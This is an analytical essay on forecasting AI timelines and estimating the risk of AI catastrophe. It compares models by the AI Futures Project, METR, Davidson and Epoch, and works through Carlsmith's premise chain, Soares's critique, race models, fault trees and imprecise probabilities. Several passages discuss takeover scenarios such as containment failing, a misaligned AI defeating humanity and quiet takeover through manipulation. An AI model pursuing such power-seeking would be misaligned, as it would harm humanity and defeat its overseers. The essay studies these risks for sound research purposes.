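About three years of the five-year shift came from changing the equations. The old model implicitly assumed that software research never gets harder, so AI that doubled research speed would permanently double the pace of progress. It also had a bug that overstated the benefit of partly automated coding. Some of the shift therefore came from correcting clear errors, not from choosing between two reasonable structures.

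The new model calculates research effort as

research taste × experiment throughput,

where research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 at the median inputs, so extra coding labour eventually stops helping. Taste multiplies throughput, so a shortage of computing power doesn't limit its effect in the same way. If taste improves fast enough, progress can accelerate with computing power fixed, which happens in 38 per cent of the simulations. At the median inputs it doesn't, and each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. If the modellers had treated taste as another form of labour in the throughput formula, an elasticity below one would have ruled out this kind of acceleration altogether.

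In the project's sensitivity analysis, a few inputs have most of the influence. The date of full coding automation depends heavily on how much quicker each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. A single number for this replaces the earlier choice between two curves, and a value of 1 means that every doubling takes the same time. Setting it to 1 moves Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently. Across the plausible values, the date ranges from 2028 to 2049. The time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

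METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests the AI Futures Model by removing much of its detail. In METR's version, the date depends most on how quickly software research gets harder and how quickly automation spreads. METR concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This suggests that the omitted details don't affect the results much, but both models include the same feedback from automation to software progress, so comparing them can't test that feedback.

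The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for an "automated coder" (an AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers) from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because data might run short. Kokotajlo moved his date back by a year. Lifland also forecast a faster takeoff, putting the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60 per cent, up from 43 per cent, partly because the model ignores AI's effect on designing and making chips. The forecasters publish these judgements about structural error separately, so readers can reject them without rejecting the model.

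### Older models with newer inputs

Changing the inputs can also change a forecast substantially. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) starts with an estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can do every task, based on comparison with the human brain. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to go from automating 20 per cent of those tasks to all of them. Each newly automated task speeds up the research that raises effective computing power.

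Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and analysed which parameters mattered most. With his preferred settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of roughly ten years is larger than the shift between the AI Futures Project's two models. The random draws could show how much the date depended on each input, but not that his central estimates assumed progress that was too slow.

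GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, sets its training requirement the same way and gives 2034 at its median settings. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well what happens once AI research is fully automated.

### When methods agree

By early 2026, the updated Full Takeoff Model, GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model all gave dates around the early 2030s, but for different milestones, so they agree less closely than the dates suggest. The first three also share the assumptions that computing power and software efficiency can be combined into one quantity, and that AI automates more tasks as that quantity grows. If progress depended instead on data that companies can get only by deploying AI, all three forecasts could be too early.

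The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate the capability that full coding automation requires. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

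In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a factor of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. The same calculation gives about 44 months if current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

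With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. It is a weak one, because each method only helps to calibrate the point at which coding is fully automated, and the rest of the model stays the same. One person also guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Forecasters using the same methods with their own inputs and adjustments were much further apart:

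| Automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

When several models rely on the same measure, a flaw in it can bias all their forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Forecasts based on uplift don't use the time horizon, but they rely heavily on surveys of staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

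### A surprise in November 2026

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

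They responded partly by filtering the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the new estimate. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. The milestone was a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
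| Linear growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's boost to research per unit of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is close to the original *AI 2027* scenario, even though the December 2025 model corrected real errors in the scenario's underlying model. The return to 2027 doesn't vindicate the old equations, because a flawed model can also produce an early date. On other measures, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about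 75 per cent.

The new forecasts depend on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. At the bottom of METR's range, an 80 per cent share would mean a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Doubling that growth would also be sensible for a company whose researchers had become more productive.

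In the same model, an overall speed-up of 1.6 requires AI to make researchers about seven times faster. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, the median answers (30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff) implied a labour speed-up of only about 1.3. That would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The disagreement is again about how much labour and computing power each contribute to research, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle with their data.

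Another disagreement concerns research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides it into predicting which small experiments will work at full scale and judging whether a better test score has any real value. AI can get quick feedback on the first skill but not on the second. AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by June 2027 if both skills improve at the AI Futures Model's rate, but by February 2029 if judgement of real value improves only a sixth as fast. A modeller who treats research taste as one skill can't represent the two improving at different rates, however widely they vary its overall rate.

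In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the new evidence strongly supports earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately supports an intelligence explosion afterwards. Earlier automation doesn't by itself show that the feedback loop will keep accelerating with computing power fixed.

### Weighting several models

In August, each forecaster gave the three methods weights, with uplift getting the most, and combined the methods' whole distributions into a weighted mixture (a linear pool).

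The median of a mixture can be very sensitive to the weights. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and another from the start of 2035 to the start of 2045. The median is in late 2030 if the earlier model has 52 per cent of the weight, and in mid-2035 if it has 48 per cent. The probability of arrival by the start of 2031 is a much steadier summary, since it changes only from 52 to 48 per cent.

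Closely related models can also get too much weight. Suppose three versions of one model each give a 60 per cent chance of arrival by 2030, and an unrelated model gives 20 per cent. Weighting all four equally gives 50 per cent. Giving half the weight to the three versions together and half to the unrelated model gives 40 per cent, which is probably better if the three versions differ only in detail.

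As with experts, a model that predicted the evidence better should gain weight. If a modeller puts 80 per cent of the weight on a model that gave an observed acceleration a 4 per cent chance, and 20 per cent on a rival that gave it a 20 per cent chance, the rival's weight rises to 56 per cent. Filtering the AI Futures Model shifts weight only between sets of inputs, leaving all of it on one set of equations. Lifland and colleagues separately looked for changes to the equations that might explain the surprise, but reached no firm conclusion.

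A weighting scheme cannot include models that nobody has built. Lifland's December 2025 adjustments, which were not derived from an equation, roughly allowed for such models by moving the date by which an automated coder was 90 per cent likely from 2062 to 2085.

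## Catastrophe estimates under different model structures

Carlsmith's chain of six premises, which gives a risk of about 5 per cent, is one of many ways to model the path to AI catastrophe. A modeller could divide the path into more or fewer steps, list the steps to survival instead of those to disaster, or add deadlines and routes that the chain leaves out. In one small example below, changing only the structure raises the estimated risk from 5 to 77.5 per cent.

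### Long chains and low answers

Most people hesitate to give a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent. If someone gives 50 per cent to every step, the product is 12.5 per cent for three steps, 1.6 per cent for six and 0.1 per cent for ten. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and argues that people can use it to make almost anything look improbable.

His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2 per cent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at 75 per cent, according to *multiple stage fallacy*.

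Silver's overall forecast could still have been reasonable. If Trump had a 75 per cent chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four, an overall figure of 1.6 per cent would follow from about a 2 per cent chance of passing all of the first four. The mistake was probably in the later stages. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged them using his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win four times.

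The standard reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for a chain of any length, so the number of steps can't bias the answer if each step is judged properly. Judging them properly can require large adjustments between steps. In the earlier example of an optimist and a pessimist, the pooled probability has to rise from 55 per cent at the first step to 99 per cent by the fourth. Someone who said 55 per cent at every step would get an overall risk of 2.8 per cent instead of 47 per cent.

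So the dispute is mostly about whether people can make such large adjustments. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this on himself. He put the three premises of a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument at 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a risk of 77 per cent. He suspected that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy, and predicted that quick guesses for the original six premises would give a lower answer, which they did, at 69 per cent.

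Carlsmith's two versions also give slightly different estimates. The shorter one drops the premise about strong incentives and merges the last three. He gives its premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. Removing a requirement can't make an outcome less likely, so this figure should be at least as high as the 5.1 per cent from the six-premise version. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise, and they are small compared with the tenfold gap between the estimates Froolow's respondents gave directly and those implied by their probabilities for each step.

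Carlsmith himself had warned that people may judge a premise without imagining that the earlier ones are true, and that their reluctance to give very high probabilities lowers the final probability as premises are added. He also warned that when an argument has very few premises, readers can overlook how many things have to happen. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. This requires several unlikely events, and describing them as one event wouldn't make them more likely.

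Carlsmith suggests that if a hidden factor links several steps, the modeller should make it a separate premise. Such factors might include a sudden jump in AI capabilities or general incompetence in human institutions. But he doubts that everything is linked. For example, the difficulty of aligning AI (making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

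One link Soares and Carlsmith discussed is between the fourth premise, which concerns a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth, which concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable of that much damage but not of disempowering humanity, so if the fourth premise holds, the fifth probably does too. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered raising his 40 per cent estimate for the fifth premise. Doubling it to 80 per cent would double his estimate of the overall risk to about 10 per cent.

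### When survival needs every step

Soares's other objection is that Carlsmith counts the steps needed for catastrophe rather than the steps needed for survival. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if three things all go well, and he gives them illustrative probabilities that are not his own estimates. The right-hand column below is an addition to his figures and shows the probability that each goes badly.

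| Condition | Goes well | Goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least 20 years to prepare | 50% | 50% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 75% | 25% |
| Researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it | 60% | 40% |
| All three, if they are independent | 22.5% | 5% |

The risk of disaster is 77.5 per cent if survival requires all three to go well, but 5 per cent if disaster requires all three to go badly. By coincidence, these figures are almost exactly the estimates given by Soares and Carlsmith, respectively.

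The two structures disagree only about the mixed cases, in which some conditions go well and others badly. These have a total probability of 72.5 per cent. If q is the average risk in them, the overall risk is

5% + 72.5% × q.

If q is 30 per cent, for example, the answer is about 27 per cent. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith in effect argues that q is well below 100 per cent. He points out that humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a fairly incompetent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem.

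Correlation between the three conditions brings the two structures' estimates closer together, because it leaves fewer mixed cases, where some conditions go well and others badly. If the conditions went well or badly together as often as their individual probabilities allow, all three would go well half the time and all three would go badly a quarter of the time. The risk would then be between 25 and 50 per cent, depending on how many of the mixed cases ended in catastrophe.

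Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a list of reasons why humanity might be fine, and estimated about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this doesn't test the argument's structure. In the new version, any one of the six reasons is enough for survival, so someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance will get a 63 in 64 chance of survival. It would be more useful to compare a list of everything disaster requires with a list of everything survival requires.

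In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) lists requirements that must all be met for humanity to survive. The state of the world has to give careful developers enough time and a workable plan, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and keep the technology from leaking. He puts the risk of ruin above 90 per cent, but concedes that the requirements are correlated and that some can substitute for others. For instance, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. He also says that however many requirements he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

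In a comment on the essay, the blogger titotal objected that it omits the premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which has the same effect as giving that premise a probability of 100 per cent. If an AI that escaped control had only a 50 per cent chance of winning, the 77.5 per cent in the example would fall to about 39 per cent. Soares's structure therefore has its own version of the problem he sees in Carlsmith's, since an optimist could list many ways for a rogue AI to fail.

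### Froolow's race against time

Carlsmith's chain has a deadline of 2070, but it doesn't track the order of events before then. In a second essay, Froolow argued that the order matters, because an AI catastrophe can't happen if researchers have already made AI safe or if another disaster has already destroyed civilisation.

Froolow therefore turned the chain into a model of which of three outcomes happens first. The first is a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, which still requires Carlsmith's steps. The second is a complete solution to alignment, after which the risk from uncontrolled AI is zero. The third is any other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or people deliberately using AI to cause mass death. The simulation runs thousands of times, drawing the time between events from answers to a survey of people interested in AI risk, and records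 which outcome happens first in each run.

Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at its average to isolate the effect of time. The original structure gave a 9.8 per cent risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, and the race structure gave 6.7 per cent, about a third less. Both figures assume that someone invents advanced AI before 2070. Part of the reduction comes from runs in which another catastrophe happened first.

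The reduction comes from the spread in the dates. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so the solution would always arrive too late in a model that used only medians. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. For example, suppose alignment takes until 2060 and a catastrophe would come in either 2045 or 2065, with equal odds. Alignment then arrives in time in half of the cases, even though the average catastrophe date is 2055.

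Moving AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the estimated risk, because researchers get more time. If catastrophe follows soon after AI is invented, adding time to the model makes much less difference. The estimate fell substantially further when Froolow counted a reliable test for misalignment as a solution, provided the test is used before anyone gives AI dangerous powers.

Some of the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent may come from double counting, because Carlsmith's third premise already covers how hard aligned systems are to build. Respondents who expected researchers to solve alignment in time may have given this premise a lower probability for that reason. Froolow tried to separate cases where alignment is trivially easy from cases where it is hard but possible, but respondents may not have made that distinction. Drawing each date separately could also split up dates that belong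 together, such as those of a respondent who expects both AI and alignment to come early.

Froolow acknowledges that the race model isn't better than Carlsmith's chain in every way. The race model treats alignment as a single event and assumes that time, not money or expertise, limits progress. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, though some reduction was predictable because adding rivals that can finish first can only lower the AI runner's chance of winning.

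### Combining a chain with outside evidence

Another group built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a decision analysis program. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or choose those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median probability of catastrophe from the reviewers' inputs is about 9 per cent. In a distribution fitted to their disagreement, one expert in ten is above 17 per cent.

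The model then adds evidence that doesn't depend on the chain. Users consider, for example, how often past predictions of human extinction were wrong, how well futurists have forecast new technology, and what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than them. They estimate the risk this evidence implies and decide how much weight to give it. If they estimate 9 per cent from the chain and 1 per cent from the outside evidence, and give the chain three times the weight, the combined risk is 7 per cent. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which give 5 per cent.

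Giving weight to outside evidence makes doubts about the whole argument explicit, but it can count them twice. Carlsmith says he had already tried to allow for such doubts in his six probabilities. A user who enters his numbers and then gives weight to outside evidence may be discounting the risk twice for the same reason.

The builders also discuss structures in which survival needs every step, and think modellers should be uncertain about which kind is right. However, users can't compare the two kinds directly because the published model contains only one detailed chain, Carlsmith's. When the builders widen the uncertainty around Carlsmith's probabilities, the median risk falls from 5 to about 0.75 per cent. This can look reassuring, but the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, which hardly changes. If survival needed every step, the same change would raise the median risk without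 changing the overall probability.

### Fault trees and missing routes

Engineers often use a fault tree when a disaster could happen in several ways. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Catastrophe needs six conditions:

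- Such an AI is possible.
- Someone builds the first version.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from doing harm.

(The model of Bostrom's and Goertzel's disagreement multiplies probabilities for these six conditions.) Lower down, OR gates show alternative routes. For example, someone could build the first version by designing a new kind of AI or by copying a human brain in software. Copying a brain is an AND branch because it requires scanning the brain, converting the scan into a digital model and running the simulation.

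Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They also mark two gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which type is right. One of these covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself. If any one measure is enough, the precautions fail only when all four do (an AND gate), but if all four are necessary, the precautions fail when any one does (an OR gate). If each measure had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the precautions would fail with a probability of 0.8 per cent under an AND gate and 76 per cent under an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could give each version of the gate a probability. If the two were equally likely, the probability of failure would be 38 per cent, which is far from the result under either gate.

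A tree also makes it easier to notice missing routes to disaster. Leaving one out always makes the total risk too low. If a model includes one route with a 5 per cent risk but misses an independent one with a 3 per cent risk, the true total is 7.9 per cent. The omission also exaggerates the effect of safeguards. Halving the risk from the first route halves the total in the incomplete model, but cuts the true total by less than a third, from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent.

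Carlsmith's chain has gaps of this kind. Participants at the workshop on the Analytica model thought the step requiring a trillion dollars of damage fit poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. Soares mentions that developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it doesn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts that such routes exist but doubts that they account for as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his estimate. His estimate also excludes routes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people misusing it, so any estimate of the total risk from AI would have to add them.

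In a model where survival requires every step, leaving out a route to survival instead makes the risk estimate too high. Barrett and Baum add branches labelled "other" for routes nobody has thought of. These branches are a useful reminder that such routes may exist, but someone still has to choose their probabilities, and leaving them out of the calculation is equivalent to choosing zero.

### When the argument itself is wrong

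Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument deals with this problem for the model as a whole. As a reminder, it is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. To judge P(A), Ord and colleagues ask whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. They multiply the three probabilities, with the second conditional on the first. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, so a simplified model can pass.

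Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists estimated that the chance of it producing a type of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

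The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody could have observed the Earth being destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean the danger is real, which is why the formula needs a separate value for P(X|not A).

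The table applies the formula to a low, a medium and a high estimate. The first column of results uses a 0.3 per cent chance that the model is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The other two use a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, which seems more realistic for a model of AI catastrophe. They show the most that a flaw could change the estimate in each direction.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Small chance of a flaw | 30% chance of a flaw, no risk if flawed | 30% chance of a flaw, certain disaster if flawed |
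|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a billion | 3 in a million | 1.4 in a billion | 30% |
| 10% | 9.97% | 7% | 37% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |

A small chance of a flaw multiplies the lowest estimate by 1,500 but leaves the middling one almost unchanged. The reason is clearer if the formula is rearranged:

change in the estimate = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

When a model's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is tiny, even a small risk if the model is flawed can be thousands of times larger, so it makes up most of the total. With a middling estimate of about 10 per cent, if the risk given a flaw is also about 10 per cent, the total stays about the same however likely a flaw is.

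Very high estimates have the same weakness as very low ones. In the last row, a claimed 1 per cent chance of survival could rise to almost 31 per cent. Soares concedes this effect when he says that the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method was wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

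The best protection against a flaw in one argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole used three arguments in sequence. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should carry a charge, and the effects of similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would have been detectable. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. AI risk models offer less of this protection because many of them, including Froolow's race model and the Analytica model, reuse Carlsmith's premises.

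A modeller who is unsure of one AI risk model can use a rival model to estimate the risk if the first is flawed. Suppose that in the first model disaster needs all three conditions to go badly, which gives a 5 per cent risk, and that in the second survival needs all three to go well, which gives a 77.5 per cent risk. If the modeller puts 70 per cent of the weight on the first and 30 per cent on the second, the combined risk is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 77.5, or about 27 per cent. Moving ten points of weight from one model to the other changes the combined risk by about seven percentage points, so the modeller can't justify a precise risk estimate without justifying a precise weight.

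## Using ranges instead of single probabilities

A modeller who is unsure whether a step has a 30 or a 50 per cent chance of happening can put a distribution over that probability and run a simulation. But anyone who has to bet on the outcome needs only the mean of the results, which is a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians think that weak evidence doesn't justify any single number, so they calculate with a set of probability distributions and report the range of answers.

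### Why a distribution still gives one number

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a black ball could be anything from zero to two-thirds. Someone who considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely would expect 30 on average, so their probability of drawing black is 30/90, or one-third. The probability of red is also one-third, so a $100 prize for drawing black should be worth as much to them as a $100 prize for drawing red.

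Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance. No single probability distribution can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. Daniel Ellsberg published this problem in 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents it as one of the motivations for using ranges. Some experiments have since found the pattern to be rarer than researchers had assumed, and people who show it may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown part.

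### Credal sets and betting prices

A credal set contains every probability distribution that someone considers compatible with the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the urn, red has a lower and upper probability of one-third, while black has a lower probability of zero and an upper probability of two-thirds. The upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

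Most definitions also require the set to contain every weighted average of its members. This makes the calculations easier because the highest and lowest values occur at the set's corners. For example, if three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1, 10 and 50 per cent, the range runs from 1 to 50 per cent, and a fourth expert's estimate of 20 per cent doesn't change it.

A range can mean two different things, and Levi (1985) argues in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* that other philosophers confuse them. A person may have one exact degree of belief but be unable to measure it precisely. They should then still act on their best estimate of it, and the Ellsberg choices are still a mistake. Or the person may have thought clearly about the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support any exact number, in which case several distributions are permissible. Levi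 thinks that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes be in this second state. Carlsmith's central estimate moved with his mood, which looks more like a measurement problem. Judgments about how hard it will be to align systems that nobody has built are a better candidate for the second state.

One way to elicit a range is to ask at what prices a person would buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains this method. The person's lower probability is the highest price they would pay for the ticket, and their upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would buy at up to 2 cents and sell at 13 cents or more, but do neither at prices in between, has a range of 2 to 13 per cent. The standard theory, due to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, instead requires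 one price at which a person would both buy and sell.

The prices still have to be consistent. A person who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on an event and 50 cents for a ticket against it would spend $1.10 on a pair that always pays $1. By a theorem, buying prices are consistent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of distributions (a credal set).

For AI catastrophe, the betting prices have to be hypothetical, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Ranges from the IDEA protocol can't replace these prices, because they still imply a single probability. An expert who is 80 per cent confident that an attack's success rate lies between 10 and 40 per cent has described part of a distribution over that rate, and the mean of that distribution is a single probability of success. Honest ranges are also hard to reward. Scoring rules such as the Brier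 score encourage forecasters to report their true probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites proofs that no single-number score for ranges can have the strict version of this property. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) is one attempt to adapt scoring rules to credal sets.

### Carlsmith's chain with ranges

A modeller who replaces each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a range can multiply the six lowest values to get the lower probability of catastrophe, and the six highest to get the upper one. If each range extends 10 percentage points either way, with a cap at 100, the results are

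0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6 per cent,

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7 per cent.

| Width of each range | Lower probability | Upper probability | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1 |
| 5 points either way | 3.0% | 8.4% | 2.8 |
| 10 points either way | 1.6% | 12.7% | 7.8 |
| 20 points either way | 0.4% | 26% | 71 |

If the input probabilities can vary by 10 percentage points either way, the conclusion that the risk exceeds 1 per cent is robust, but the conclusion that it exceeds 5 per cent isn't. If they can vary by 20 points, neither conclusion is robust.

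A Monte Carlo simulation would give a much narrower range. If every value within 10 points of each estimate is equally likely and the six draws are independent, about nine in ten results fall between 3 and 7.5 per cent, because the draws are rarely all low or all high. The interval calculation doesn't assume independence, so it allows for a single mistake that affects all six estimates. Carlsmith found that sampling from distributions somewhat narrowed his own range of 1 to 40 per cent, but he cautioned that it missed some kinds of correlation.

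Multiplying endpoints gives the exact range here because each input appears only once in the formula. If an input appears more than once, working through the formula with ranges can make the answer too wide. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, give the example of a robot that tries to move forward twice and succeeds each time with a probability between 60 and 90 per cent. The probability that both moves succeed is between 36 and 81 per cent. The probability that exactly one succeeds is

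a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b,

where a and b are the two success probabilities. Its true range is 18 to 48 per cent. Calculating the range of each term separately and adding them gives 12 to 72 per cent, because the lowest value of one term and the lowest value of the other require different values of a and b. The wider range is safe, in that it always contains the true one, but it could hide a robust conclusion.

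### What the endpoints leave out

Two policies can have overlapping ranges even when one is better under every distribution in the set. Suppose a safeguard halves the probability of one of Carlsmith's steps. The range for the whole chain then falls from 1.6–12.7 to 0.8–6.3 per cent. The ranges overlap between 1.6 and 6.3 per cent, but the safeguard halves the risk under every distribution in the set.

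The opposite can also happen. In the earlier model of Bostrom's and Goertzel's disagreement, isolating the AI changes the range from 10–51 to 10.6–48 per cent. Isolation helps on Bostrom's numbers and does harm on Goertzel's, but only the full set shows this, not the two ranges alone.

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) shows that keeping only the endpoints of each range can also lose information in a person's original judgements. Someone judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy these judgements give a win 33 to 50 per cent, a draw 25 to 50 and a loss 0 to 33. A bet that gains $1 on a win and loses $1 on a draw can't have an expected loss, because a win is at least as likely as a draw. But someone who knew only the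 three ranges would have to allow for a 33 per cent chance of a win and a 50 per cent chance of a draw, which would give an expected loss of 17 cents. Experts on AI risk may find it easier to agree on which of two dangers is more likely than on a number for either, and a credal set can represent such comparisons directly.

### When nobody knows how the steps are related

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them already allows for dependence between the steps. If people instead estimate each step separately, as when different teams test different safeguards, the modeller may have no idea how the steps are related. Bounds named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet then give the possible range. For n events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

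max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ),

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

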